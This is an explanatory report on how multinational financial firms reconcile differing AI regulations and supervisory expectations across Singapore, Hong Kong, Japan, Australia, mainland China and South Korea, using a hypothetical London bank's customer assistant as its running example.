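# How multinational firms reconcile differing AI rules and supervisory expectations in Asia-Pacific

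## What supervisory expectations are and whom they bind

Asia-Pacific has no common AI law or regulator, so companies that use artificial intelligence in several of its countries work under several sets of rules at once. South Korea and mainland China have binding rules on AI, while Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan and Australia rely mostly on existing law and on guidance from industry regulators. For banks and insurers, much of that guidance takes the form of supervisory expectations, which are statements by a financial regulator of what it will look for when it examines a firm. Falling short of one is not in itself an offence, but firms treat many of them as close to compulsory.

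Suppose a London-based bank wants to offer customers the same AI assistant in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, mainland China and Australia. The assistant answers questions about accounts, explains products and helps people fill in loan applications. The bank buys the underlying model from a technology company and builds the rest centrally. It must answer to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the Financial Services Agency in Tokyo, the Financial Services Commission in Seoul, several Chinese authorities and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). Any of them may want to know who tested the assistant and who is responsible for its mistakes. At least in Singapore, the bank remains responsible even when it buys the model from another company, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI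 under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

The bank is hypothetical, but its way of working is common. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, told MAS in January that many parent companies develop AI tools and their controls centrally for use across jurisdictions. Many also keep a single global AI inventory, which records where the firm uses AI, for what purpose and who is responsible for it.

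### How a guideline acquires force

MAS's *Tenets of Effective Regulation* distinguishes regulation from supervision. Regulation means making legally enforceable rules through legislation, regulations, directions and notices, and a regulator can punish a breach of these rules directly. Supervisory expectations belong to supervision, which means monitoring and assessing a particular firm's finances, governance, controls and conduct.

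The guidelines on AI risk that MAS issued on 7 October 2026 are of this second sort. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) described them as supervisory expectations that firms may tailor to their own risks. Other sources use stronger language. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists dates in October 2027 and October 2028 when "requirements" enter into force, and Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* described the draft as containing detailed controls that firms "must adopt". These terms are legally imprecise, but they roughly describe how a bank's compliance department will treat the guidelines.

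The reason is that a supervisor can act on a poor assessment of a firm. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, a law firm's guide to Singapore's rules on cloud outsourcing, explains that contravening a MAS notice is a criminal offence, while contravening a MAS guideline is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. But how well a firm observes the guidelines can affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk. MAS can then demand extra measures, or require the firm to change an outsourcing arrangement or bring the service back in-house. For the London bank, bringing the service in-house would mean rebuilding the assistant without its supplier.

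Under the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Supervisory Policy Manual* (2024), even "statutory" guidelines, which the HKMA issues under the Banking Ordinance, do not themselves have the force of law. But if a bank fails to follow any guideline in the manual, statutory or not, that may call into question whether it still meets the minimum criteria for its authorization, or licence. Failing to follow a statutory guideline may also breach the underlying provision of the Ordinance, because the guideline records how the HKMA interprets that provision. Banks' lawyers therefore pay attention to the HKMA's wording, in which "should" and "must" normally mark a minimum standard, while "should preferably" and "may" mark advice.

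Inspections can affect organisations even when they find no breach. According to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in Singapore and Hong Kong* (2026), Hong Kong's privacy commissioner began compliance checks on 60 organisations in January 2026. The commissioner found that 95% of them used AI in daily operations and that none had contravened the privacy ordinance, but still recommended governance structures, AI audits, staff training and incident response plans. An organisation that ignores this advice breaks no law, but it may have to explain why if something later goes wrong.

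The most expensive supervisory measure is a higher capital requirement. Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier business counts for more. One component of that total covers operational risk, the risk of losses from failed systems, processes or people. If a supervisor applies a multiplier to that component, the bank needs more capital for the same business. Suppose a bank has S$10 billion of risk-weighted assets for operational risk and must hold capital equal to 10% of them. A multiplier of 1.8 raises those assets to S$18 billion and the required capital from S$1 billion to S$1.8 billion.

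MAS did this to DBS, Singapore's largest bank, applying a multiplier of 1.5 after a severe outage in 2021. After two more disruptions in March and May 2023, it raised the multiplier to 1.8, which brought the total extra capital to about S$1.6 billion, according to The Asian Banker's *MAS imposes further additional capital requirement on DBS for banking service disruption*. That November MAS also barred the bank from making non-essential IT changes and acquiring new business ventures. Singapore Law Watch's *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays* reported that those curbs ended in April 2024 but the multiplier remained. At the end of 2025, DBS was still counting a charge for the 2023 disruptions, according to the *Capital management and planning* chapter of its annual report.

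Australia has used the same tool against poor risk management more broadly. In April 2025 APRA (2025) raised ANZ's capital add-on from A$750 million to A$1 billion, citing the bank's weak management of non-financial risks and weak risk culture. It also accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from ANZ. Six months later APRA (2025) announced the removal of the last A$500 million of a similar add-on for Westpac, which had finished a multi-year programme of repairs. HKMA's *Supervisory Review Process* (2025) describes Hong Kong's standing procedure for setting capital requirements bank by bank, and its annex lists the major supervisory guidelines that apply to the assessment.

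None of these cases concerned AI; each followed outages or broad failings in how a bank managed risk. A supervisor who found an incomplete AI inventory, and no harm to any customer, would have a much weaker case for a capital add-on, and nobody outside the authorities can say how much extra capital the bank would have to hold. The cases do show that supervisors impose add-ons on large banks and can keep them in place for years.

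Expectations also apply to individuals. According to a client briefing by Clifford Chance (2020), one intended outcome of MAS's guidelines on personal accountability is that senior managers are responsible for the actions of their staff and for the business under them. If the assistant misleads borrowers, the executive who runs retail lending cannot simply blame the technology team. Under the same guidelines, a firm with 50 or more staff may still decide that a specific piece of guidance is irrelevant to its business, but according to Conventus Law (2020) it should be ready to justify the choice and show that it achieves the same outcome by other means.

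### How a statute differs

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Financier Worldwide's *Innovation, regulation and credit risks in APAC financial services* (2026) called it the region's first comprehensive, legally binding AI statute. Such a law applies to anyone who falls within its terms, with or without a financial licence, and its text specifies the penalties. A company cannot decide that a duty is irrelevant and offer a substitute, but it can contest a fine.

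With a supervisory expectation, nearly everything depends on discretion. The firm can negotiate how it complies, but it does not know in advance what non-compliance will cost, and the answer may depend on what else the examiner has found. So it would be a mistake to rank the six markets by whether they have an AI law and assume that the ones without are lenient. Treharne (2025), in *Navigating APAC's Mixed Approach to AI Regulation*, put China's fines for AI misuse in the millions of dollars. The extra capital that MAS required of DBS ran to more than a billion. The two are not the same kind of cost, since a fine is gone and capital still belongs to the bank. But capital has a price. If shareholders want a return eight percentage points higher than the bank pays on its debt, holding an extra S$1.6 billion costs something like S$130 million a year. (DBS had capital well above its minimum at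 the end of 2025 and was returning some of it to shareholders, so the true burden was probably lower.)

### Home and host supervisors, branches and subsidiaries

A bank that works abroad has one home supervisor, in the country where the group has its head office, and a host supervisor in each other country where it has an office. The home supervisor oversees the whole group, including its foreign offices. Each host oversees what happens in its own market. British supervisors therefore also have an interest in the London bank's assistant, as part of the group's overall risk, even if no British customer uses it. Supervisors also talk to one another, and Baker McKenzie notes that when a firm outsources a service, MAS may contact the firm's home or host regulators directly.

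How much a host can demand depends partly on the legal form of the local office. A branch is part of the parent company, so its debts are the parent's debts and it has no board of its own. A subsidiary is a separate local company owned by the parent, with its own board, licence and capital, and the host supervises it much as it would a domestic bank. DBS, for instance, divides capital among its companies so that every subsidiary can meet the requirements of its own jurisdiction. A host can easily impose a capital add-on like ANZ's on a subsidiary. With a branch, it usually has to act through the licence, limits on what the office may do, or the home supervisor.

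Governance expectations also depend on whether an office is a branch or a subsidiary. Guidance addressed to a board of directors makes little sense for a branch, which has no board. MAS's *Guidelines on Risk Management Practices* (2013) apply broadly to all financial institutions but acknowledge that certain sections are more relevant to locally incorporated ones. If the bank's Hong Kong office is a subsidiary, its directors have to understand the assistant well enough to oversee it. If it is a branch, people at head office or on a regional committee have that responsibility.

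The distinction between a branch and a subsidiary matters less where customers are concerned. MAS regards its fair-dealing principles as standards for a firm's operations wherever the firm is incorporated and wherever its customers are, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS expands application of fair dealing guidelines to all financial institutions*. The draft on AI that MAS published in November 2025 also treated branches and subsidiaries alike. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary, explains that either could rely on its overseas group's AI framework, provided the framework met MAS's expectations. Whether a firm can do so depends mainly on that condition, which supervisors interpret differently.

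Another question is which systems a host supervisor may ask about. ASIFMA wanted MAS to define which AI use is relevant to Singapore, and listed three possibilities: AI that supports clients with accounts booked there, AI that staff there use, and AI inside global platforms that have little to do with Singapore. If every host supervisor used the broadest definition, six supervisors could each examine the same central system.

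### Three ways to respond

Suppose the supervisor in one market expects staff to check every loan refusal the assistant drafts, and the other five supervisors expect less. The bank can level up, which means applying the strictest requirement it faces in any market to all its offices. Staff then check every refusal in all six markets, and the bank runs one process.

The bank can fragment, running different systems, models or controls in different countries. If one country requires customer data to stay inside its borders, the bank might host a separate copy of the assistant there, perhaps on a different model, and serve the other five countries from a regional data centre.

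Alternatively, the bank can use regulatory arbitrage, which means placing, timing, classifying or structuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies. It might launch in the most permissive market and delay launching in the strictest. It might classify the assistant as an internal tool even though call-centre staff read its answers out to customers. Arbitrage is not necessarily illegal, and it is hard to identify from outside because a delayed launch can also reflect ordinary caution.

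In practice, firms mix these approaches. Leesa Soulodre, a venture capitalist whom Treharne interviewed, said that the companies that cope best run a global baseline with add-ons for each jurisdiction, and that "five markets should not require five separate implementations". This combines levelling up, for the baseline, with fragmenting, for the add-ons. Kensaku Takase, a partner at Baker McKenzie in Tokyo, told Treharne that companies deeply invested in AI avoid anything that could slow innovation and so take a less stringent approach. Treharne summed this up as anchoring to the region's least restrictive regimes. The two accounts conflict, and both are practitioners' impressions, not based on a count of firms.

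### When requirements add up and when they collide

Which response makes sense depends on how the requirements differ, and people often call any difference a conflict.

Some requirements don't conflict. If one authority wants an entry in an AI inventory, another wants a filing before launch and a third wants a label on AI-generated text, the bank can do all three, though this takes staff time and causes delay.

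Other requirements differ only in degree. Suppose one supervisor expects a bank to keep the assistant's logs for at least two years and another expects at least five. A bank that keeps all logs for five years satisfies both. In general, a firm that meets the highest minimum meets all the others. Levelling up relies on this, so it works only when the requirements can be measured on the same scale and become stricter in the same direction.

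One system cannot satisfy every market's rules when one market's maximum is lower than another's minimum. For example, a bank cannot use a single retention period if one market requires it to keep logs for at least five years and another market's privacy rule requires it to delete the same logs after one. Separate systems often solve this problem, because each market's rule then covers only its own customers' records. They do not help when a home supervisor insists on seeing full records from a foreign office and the host country's law forbids sending them abroad. The firm then has to negotiate with the authorities or give up the business.

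Two countries' rules truly conflict only when one requires what the other prohibits, or when they impose incompatible duties. Such conflicts are rarer than the usual language suggests. Treharne writes that "a green light in one country is a red light in another", but a green light only permits an activity. A bank that leaves an AI assistant out of the market where it is forbidden breaks neither country's rules, though it may lose customers.

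### Why finance is the main case

Banks and insurers show most clearly how supervisory expectations work because they need licences. Most of the ways of applying pressure described above depend on a continuing relationship between a firm and an authority that can examine it and ultimately close it. Financial supervisors have also written the most detailed expectations on AI, with help from the industry. In March 2026, for example, MAS published a handbook on managing AI risk that a consortium of 24 financial firms helped develop. Linklaters expected even MAS's draft guidelines to require a major compliance effort from firms in Singapore.

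These features make banks unusual. Typically, a phone maker or an AI developer has no capital requirement that a supervisor could raise, and far fewer officials have a standing right to inspect its records. Voluntary guidance probably influences such companies less than it influences banks, so banks' responses to it are a poor guide to how these companies will respond.

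## What supervisors in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan and Australia expect

Of these four jurisdictions, only Japan has a general AI statute, and it imposes no fines. Most of the detailed expectations come from financial supervisors. In Singapore, MAS has written one set of guidelines for every kind of financial firm, while Hong Kong's banking and securities regulators each write their own. Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) has published a discussion paper. In Australia, APRA relies on binding standards for operational risk and information security that it did not write with AI in mind.

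### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in financial firms' use of AI in 2018. It published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and the final version on 7 October 2026. In *From principles to practice*, a commentary on the draft, the law firm Hogan Lovells thought MAS was increasingly likely to assess AI governance in routine inspections and in thematic reviews, which look at one topic across several firms.

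Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reported that the final guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert adds that this includes generative AI and AI agents. The guidelines therefore cover insurers, fund managers and payment companies as well as banks, and old credit-scoring models as well as new chatbots. MAS can cover all of these firms in one document because it supervises them all, so a group with a bank, an insurer and a securities business in Singapore can work from a single text.

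MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI risk, with clear accountability, and to set the firm's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will accept. The London bank in the earlier example might specify that its assistant may draft a loan refusal but never send it, or that the bank will withdraw the assistant if more than a set share of its answers about fees are wrong. A promise to "use AI responsibly" would be too vague. For firms with material exposure to AI, MAS's draft also proposed cross-functional oversight, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. In practice, risk, legal, technology and business managers would share responsibility, so that the technology department does not supervise itself.

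Most of the known detail comes from the draft, under which a firm should first identify its uses of AI and list them in an inventory. This is hard because AI now arrives inside software that a firm bought for other reasons. For example, the supplier of a customer database may add automatic summaries in a routine update, and the compliance department will not hear of it unless the firm has a procedure for asking.

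The firm should then carry out a materiality assessment of each use, which rates how much harm it could do. Hogan Lovells list the factors in the draft:

- impact, meaning the consequences for the firm, its customers and others if the AI fails or malfunctions
- complexity, which depends on the technology, how the firm applies it and the data it uses
- reliance, meaning how much autonomy the AI has and how much human oversight there is in the process it supports.

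Suppose the bank's staff use a language model to tidy up the minutes of internal meetings, and its assistant uses the same model to tell customers which documents they need for a mortgage. The technology is equally complex in both uses, but the author of the minutes rereads them and a mistake harms few people, whereas customers act on the assistant's answers without anyone at the bank reading them first. The bank should rate the two uses differently, which it can only do if its inventory lists uses as well as models.

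The rating also depends on whose losses the bank counts. The assistant may be a minor tool for a group with 30 million customers and still handle most enquiries at its Singapore subsidiary. A rating made in London for the whole group could badly understate the harm a failure would cause in Singapore.

The rating decides how strict the life-cycle controls must be. Under the draft, a firm should use data that is representative and fit for purpose, test each use in proportion to its rating, and decide how explainable the AI's results need to be. The people who monitor the AI need the skills to do so and the authority to act. The firm must run the AI in a secure environment with restricted access. It should document development well enough for an independent reviewer to understand the system and potentially replicate its results.

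Replication is probably the most awkward of these for a firm that buys its model. The London bank did not train the model, so it cannot repeat the training. It can record the model version, its instructions to the model, the documents the assistant drew on and the results of its own tests. But if the supplier then replaces that version, the bank cannot reproduce an answer that a customer complained about six months earlier, even with complete records. The bank therefore needs a contract that gives it notice of changes and, ideally, access to the old version for some time afterwards.

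A bank stays responsible for a model it buys, so it needs to know how the supplier built and tested the model. The draft asked firms to consider how open a supplier is about its handling of key risks. A bank that gets little information from its supplier can test more heavily itself, restrict what the AI may do, or buy from someone else.

MAS also expects firms to maintain the capability they need to use AI. The draft covered the recruitment, training and conduct of staff who develop or deploy AI, and the resilience of the infrastructure that supports it.

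These expectations are proportionate. In the draft, MAS expected the full framework only from firms that use AI as an integrated part of their business processes, and basic policies from the rest. Linklaters judged the draft generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, a binding law that specifies which uses count as high-risk. In Singapore, firms rate the risk of their own uses, which gives them more freedom but also means that an examiner can later disagree with the rating.

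### Singapore's timetable, and AI agents

The clearest change from the draft is that firms now have two deadlines. MAS had proposed a single transition period of 12 months after it issued the guidelines, as Linklaters reported. Firms should now meet the expectations on oversight and on risk management systems, such as inventories and ratings, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet those on life-cycle controls and capability.

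The order makes sense, since a firm needs ratings before it can match its controls to them. But a firm that rates an AI use as highly material in late 2027, and has few controls on it, will have documented a weakness up to a year before the guidelines expect a remedy. Other MAS expectations, such as those on technology risk and outsourcing, apply throughout, so an examiner who reads the inventory in that year can take that weakness into account.

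MAS also gave third-party AI more prominence. The draft treated it as one of several life-cycle controls, while MAS's summary of the final version lists it as one of four key expectations, alongside oversight, life-cycle risk management and proportionality. MAS kept the broad scope and the principles-based approach, for which it said respondents to the consultation had shown "strong support", though ASIFMA had asked for a narrower definition of Singapore-relevant AI.

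The MAS guidelines already apply to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps, such as making payments, with limited human input. MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. The speed of these systems makes them hard for staff to oversee, because a bank can ask an employee to approve each loan refusal but not each of several thousand small treasury transactions an hour.

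In July 2026 MAS and a group of firms published a white paper proposing software checkpoints that verify and record an AI agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). The checkpoints are meant to catch actions outside the agent's mandate or risk limits. Industry participants have tested the framework in payments and treasury operations, wealth management, compliance reviews and client services. As an industry proposal, it has less standing than the guidelines. It also depends on sensible limits, because a checkpoint will pass an unwise payment that falls within them.

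A different problem arises when the agent belongs to the customer. If software asks the London bank to move money from an account, the bank needs to know which agent it is, whom it acts for and what it is authorised to do. Tan (2026), in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, reported in November that MAS would develop a protocol to help financial institutions establish these things. Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, said that many institutions had yet to establish terms or channels for agents to use their services.

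### Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, the AI guidance that applies to a firm depends on its licence. The HKMA supervises banks, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) supervises brokers, fund managers and investment advisers, and the Insurance Authority supervises insurers. A group whose bank runs an AI customer assistant and whose securities company publishes AI-assisted research has to read guidance from both the HKMA and the SFC.

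The HKMA issued its newest document, the "ART" framework, on 15 October 2026, eight days after MAS published its guidelines. The HKMA has issued guidance on AI since November 2019, when it sent banks twelve high-level principles. Under these principles, the board and senior management are accountable for the results of AI applications, and banks should validate those applications, keep them auditable and oversee their suppliers. A second circular that month, on consumer protection, covered governance, fairness, transparency and data privacy.

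In a circular of 19 August 2024, the HKMA extended the consumer protection principles to generative AI, and the circular applies closely to the London bank's assistant. It said that banks at an early stage of using generative AI with customers should keep a "human in the loop", so that a person retains control of decisions and can make sure the model's output is accurate and not misleading. Banks should tell customers that they are dealing with generative AI, and explain its purpose and limitations. They should also let customers opt out and deal with a person or, if that is not possible, at least let them request a review of the AI's decisions.

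Meeting that last expectation costs more than providing a disclosure notice. If a tenth of the assistant's users ask for a person, the bank has to employ enough people to help them, in the right languages and at the right hours. The phrase "early stage" suggests that the HKMA may accept less human involvement as the technology and the banks mature, but a bank that reduces it will want evidence that the assistant performs well enough.

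The HKMA also presses banks to use AI. In September 2024 it asked them to study whether AI could improve their monitoring of suspicious transactions and to submit plans by the end of March 2025. Avoiding AI is therefore not always the cautious choice, since a bank that declines to use it for this purpose may have to explain why its older methods are good enough.

The SFC's circular of 12 November 2024 is narrower and, on one point, much stricter. It covers generative AI language models, which produce text, when a licensed firm uses them to offer services or functions connected with its regulated activities. It applies whether the firm, another company in its group or an outside supplier provides the model, and it includes open-source models. It does not cover a fraud detector that uses other kinds of machine learning.

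The SFC set out four core principles: the responsibility of senior management, the management of model risk, cybersecurity and data risk, and the management of suppliers. Firms may apply them according to how much harm a given use could do. But the SFC itself classed one group of uses as high-risk, namely giving investors or clients investment recommendations, investment advice or investment research. For these a firm should:

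- validate the model and monitor it on a continuing basis
- have a person review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user
- test whether the output stays sound when users phrase their questions differently
- tell clients that they are interacting with AI and that its output may be inaccurate.

Review by a person is probably the most demanding expectation for customer-facing AI in any of these four jurisdictions. Suppose a client of the London bank's securities company asks the assistant at 11 p.m. whether to sell a bond fund. If the answer amounts to investment advice, a member of staff should check its accuracy before the client sees it, so the chat is no longer instant. The firm could employ reviewers around the clock or limit the assistant to general facts about products. Limiting it is cheaper, but the firm must then train it to recognise when a question about a fund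 has become a request for advice, because clients won't point this out.

The circular took effect immediately, but the SFC accepted that some firms would need time to update their policies and said it would be pragmatic. The SFC also reminded firms of their duty to notify it of significant changes to the nature of their business or services, and encouraged those planning high-risk uses to talk to it early.

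The SFC's circular, like the HKMA's guidelines, lacks the force of law, but the SFC can discipline a licensed firm for misconduct or because it no longer considers the firm fit and proper. The maximum fine is HK$10 million or three times the profit the firm made or the loss it avoided, whichever is higher. If a client lost money on an AI recommendation that no one had checked, the SFC would have a reason to discipline the firm under its existing conduct rules. The circular would help to show what a careful firm would have done.

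### Japan

Japan's AI statute works mainly by encouragement. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September 2025. The Act set up a cabinet headquarters for AI strategy, led by the prime minister, and required the government to draw up a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Businesses that develop, provide or use AI have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. If improper use of AI has harmed people's rights and interests, the government can investigate and then give businesses guidance and advice.

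The Act imposes a formally binding duty to cooperate but sets no penalty for businesses that ignore it. Data protection, copyright, consumer and financial law also apply to AI in Japan. The Act adds a channel through which officials can question and advise companies, and large companies in Japan usually take official advice seriously. Foreign groups may find the value of that channel hard to judge from head office, because the Act does not specify what happens to a company that declines to cooperate.

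The FSA's main document on AI in finance is a discussion paper, first published in March 2025 as a basis for dialogue. The FSA planned to revise it as practice developed. The paper drew on a survey of 130 financial firms, over 90% of which already used AI of some kind. Many let staff use generative AI for tasks such as summarising and translation, while fewer let it deal directly with customers.

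The FSA's paper puts more emphasis than MAS does on the risk of avoiding AI, warning that a firm that does so may see the quality of its services fall behind over the long term. The FSA considered existing financial rules largely neutral about technology and already applicable to AI, so it saw no immediate need for new ones. It offered instead to clarify how the rules apply where uncertainty holds firms back. The paper describes what firms are trying on the hard problems, such as explaining results, preventing bias and dealing with false output from generative models, and asks for views.

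A discussion paper sets no binding requirements, but large banks in Japan also work under the Principles for Model Risk Management, which the FSA issued in November 2021. Model risk is the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model. The eight principles cover much of what MAS now asks for on AI. Under them, banks should identify their models, keep an inventory, rate each model's risk, validate models independently, monitor them, manage models bought from vendors and subject the whole process to internal audit. The FSA wrote the principles chiefly for systemically important banks, those whose failure could damage the wider financial system.

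Japan's requirements therefore vary widely with the size of the firm. If one of the country's largest banks uses machine learning to set credit limits, it should already have that model in an inventory, with a risk rating and a validation report. A small insurer that does the same has only the discussion paper and general insurance law to guide it. The principles also fit some AI better than others. A bank can validate a credit model by comparing its predictions with the loans that later went bad. The assistant has no comparable single measure, so the bank has to decide for itself what counts as a wrong answer, how many answers to sample and who will mark them.

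### Australia

Australia's expectations have the firmest legal basis of the four, though little of that law mentions AI. In April 2026 APRA wrote to the industry about AI. The letter is guidance, but it is based on prudential standards that APRA makes under legislation and that bind banks, insurers and pension funds. APRA can therefore act without a new rule when an AI failure breaches one of these standards.

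CPS 230, the standard on operational risk, has applied since 1 July 2025. Firms had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to make existing contracts with service providers comply. A firm must identify its critical operations and set, for each one, the longest disruption and the greatest data loss it can tolerate, and the minimum service it will maintain during a disruption. It must have a tested plan for staying within those limits.

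The list of critical operations matters most for the London bank's assistant. Unless a firm can justify doing otherwise, it must treat customer enquiries as critical, along with payments and deposit-taking for a bank and claims processing for an insurer. If the assistant answers 70% of enquiries and its supplier's model goes down for two days, the bank needs another way to answer customers within the limit it set, but it no longer has the call-centre staff it let go when the assistant arrived. This requirement becomes harder to meet as the assistant improves and takes over more enquiries.

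CPS 230 also requires a firm to tell APRA within 72 hours of becoming aware of an operational incident likely to have a material effect, and within 24 hours if a disruption takes a critical operation outside its tolerance. The firm must keep a register of its material service providers, send it to APRA each year, and notify APRA before entering into a material offshoring arrangement. A bank that moves its Australian assistant to a regional data centre in Singapore may have to notify APRA first, depending on how important the service is.

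APRA's information security standard, CPS 234, took effect in July 2019. It makes the board ultimately responsible for information security and requires a firm to classify its information assets by how critical and sensitive they are, including those that other companies manage for it. The firm must test its security controls and report a material incident to APRA within 72 hours. An outsider who types a message that tricks a bank's AI assistant into revealing a customer's balance causes an information security incident under the standard, even without stealing a password.

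The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates how firms treat their customers. In October 2024 it published *Beware the gap*, a review of 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. ASIC counted 624 AI uses in operation or development, 57% of which were less than two years old or not yet in use. Only 12 firms had AI policies that referred to fairness or related ideas, and only 10 had policies on telling customers about AI, but 61% of the firms planned to use more AI in the following year.

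ASIC's review describes a gap between how fast firms adopt AI and how fast they improve their governance of it. The review created no new obligations, but ASIC reminded firms that their existing duty to provide financial services "efficiently, honestly and fairly" applies whatever technology they use. The data cover a small group of firms at the end of 2023, before much of the growth in generative AI, so the figures are out of date. They are still a useful guide to what ASIC will look for, and a firm that still has no policy on fairness or disclosure could hardly claim it had no warning.

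In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it decided not to introduce them as a separate regime and to rely instead on existing laws and sector regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to monitor and advise. The decision changed less for financial firms than for others, because APRA and ASIC already had powers over them.

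From 10 December 2026, a new binding rule in Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in certain automated decisions, and what kinds of decisions those programs make or help to make. The rule applies where a program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests, as refusing a loan would.

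The law refers to computer programs rather than AI, so it can cover a simple scoring formula that a firm would leave out of its AI inventory. A program that doesn't make the decision itself is covered only if what it does is "substantially and directly related" to making the decision. The bank may have nothing to disclose if the assistant only collects documents for a loan officer, but it probably does if the assistant produces a risk score that the officer nearly always follows, even though a person signs the letter. The new duty requires only disclosure in the policy and doesn't give customers a right to an explanation of an individual decision or to a review by a person.

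### The four side by side

| | Main documents | Legal force | Scope | Most demanding expectation | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | MAS Guidelines on AI Risk Management | Guidance that affects MAS's assessment of a firm | All financial institutions and all AI | Controls over the whole life of each AI use, including bought-in AI, scaled to its rating | 7 October 2027 for oversight, inventory and ratings; 7 October 2028 for life-cycle controls and capability |
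| Hong Kong | HKMA circulars and "ART" framework; SFC circular | Guidance, with licensing and disciplinary powers behind it | Banks (HKMA); generative language models in securities firms' regulated activities (SFC) | A person checks AI-generated investment advice before the client sees it | August 2024 (HKMA circular on generative AI); November 2024 (SFC); October 2026 ("ART" issued) |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act; FSA discussion paper; model risk principles | Statute without fines; discussion paper; supervisory principles | All businesses that develop, provide or use AI (Act); financial firms (paper); chiefly the largest banks (principles) | Inventory, rating and independent validation of models at the largest banks | September 2025 (Act); March 2025 (first version of paper); November 2021 (principles) |
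| Australia | APRA letter with CPS 230 and CPS 234; ASIC review; Privacy Act amendment | Binding standards and statute; letter and review are guidance | Banks, insurers and pension funds (APRA); financial services and credit firms (ASIC); organisations under the Privacy Act | Keeping critical operations, including customer enquiries, within set limits when a supplier fails | July 2019 (CPS 234); July 2025 (CPS 230); 10 December 2026 (Privacy Act duty) |

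In all four jurisdictions, a firm is responsible for its services even when another company supplies the technology, and senior people are responsible for how the firm manages the risk. All four let firms put more effort into uses that could do more harm. Fines come from general financial, privacy or consumer law rather than a special penalty for breaching an AI guideline.

Of the terms these supervisors share, "human oversight" is the most misleading. MAS's draft asked for oversight in line with the rating of each use, which might mean a person who samples answers every week. The HKMA's 2024 circular called for a person to retain control at an early stage of deployment. The SFC wants someone to check high-risk output before the client sees it. A group policy that promises "appropriate human oversight" everywhere could mean any of these, so an examiner in Hong Kong would still have to ask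 which one the bank uses.

Record-keeping differs in a similar way. MAS wants a list of AI uses, while the FSA's principles call for a list of models and CPS 230 calls for a list of important suppliers. The London bank's assistant would appear once in the list of uses. It might appear several times in the list of models, if the bank counts the components that sort enquiries and search for documents as separate models. The list of suppliers would include the language model's supplier but leave out anything the bank had built itself.

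## What the law requires in China and South Korea

Mainland China's binding rules on AI apply mostly before launch, when a company must submit its model for review. South Korea lets a company launch without permission but requires notices, safeguards and records. Financial regulators in both countries add their own rules, and one of South Korea's matters more to a bank than the AI law does.

### Offering a generative AI service to the public in China

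In China, the main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company that only offers the technology through a programming interface also counts as a provider. The London bank and the company that sells it a model could therefore both be providers.

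The bank first has to decide where to run the assistant. If it serves mainland customers from Singapore and the service falls short of Chinese law, the CAC can have other agencies block the service. Running the assistant through a Chinese subsidiary reduces that risk, but the bank must then follow the rules on foreign investment and get any permit that Chinese law requires for the service. A bank with a licensed subsidiary in Shanghai has an advantage here over a foreign app developer with no Chinese company.

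Next, the bank must work out whether it needs a security assessment. The April 2023 draft would have required one for every public service (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text requires one only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase it does not define. Rules from 2018 apply similar words to forums, chat groups, livestreams and other services through which users can reach an audience. An assistant that tells one customer at a time about a mortgage does not let users reach an audience, so the bank could argue that it needs no assessment. But officials have read the phrase broadly for chatbots, and a bank that wrongly skips the assessment may have to suspend the service, so it is safer to ask the CAC's provincial office before launch.

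For a generative AI service, the review is a model filing. The provider applies to the provincial office, which examines the documents, may test the model and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing. The application includes the provider's own safety assessment, its rules for annotating training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. Although this is called a filing, the provider should not launch until the authorities have accepted the application.

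The provider assesses itself against a national standard that took effect in November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the final version includes much more than the draft about keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. The translators doubted that the authorities could enforce the stricter measures because Chinese developers release new models so quickly.

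An earlier technical document, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, called for a list of about 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The provider had to test its model on at least 1,000 of those questions and show that at least 90% of the answers were acceptable. It also needed a set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. In samples from these sets, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer covered China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a general chatbot could not pass by refusing to discuss politics. A service for a single field could leave out subjects it did not deal with.

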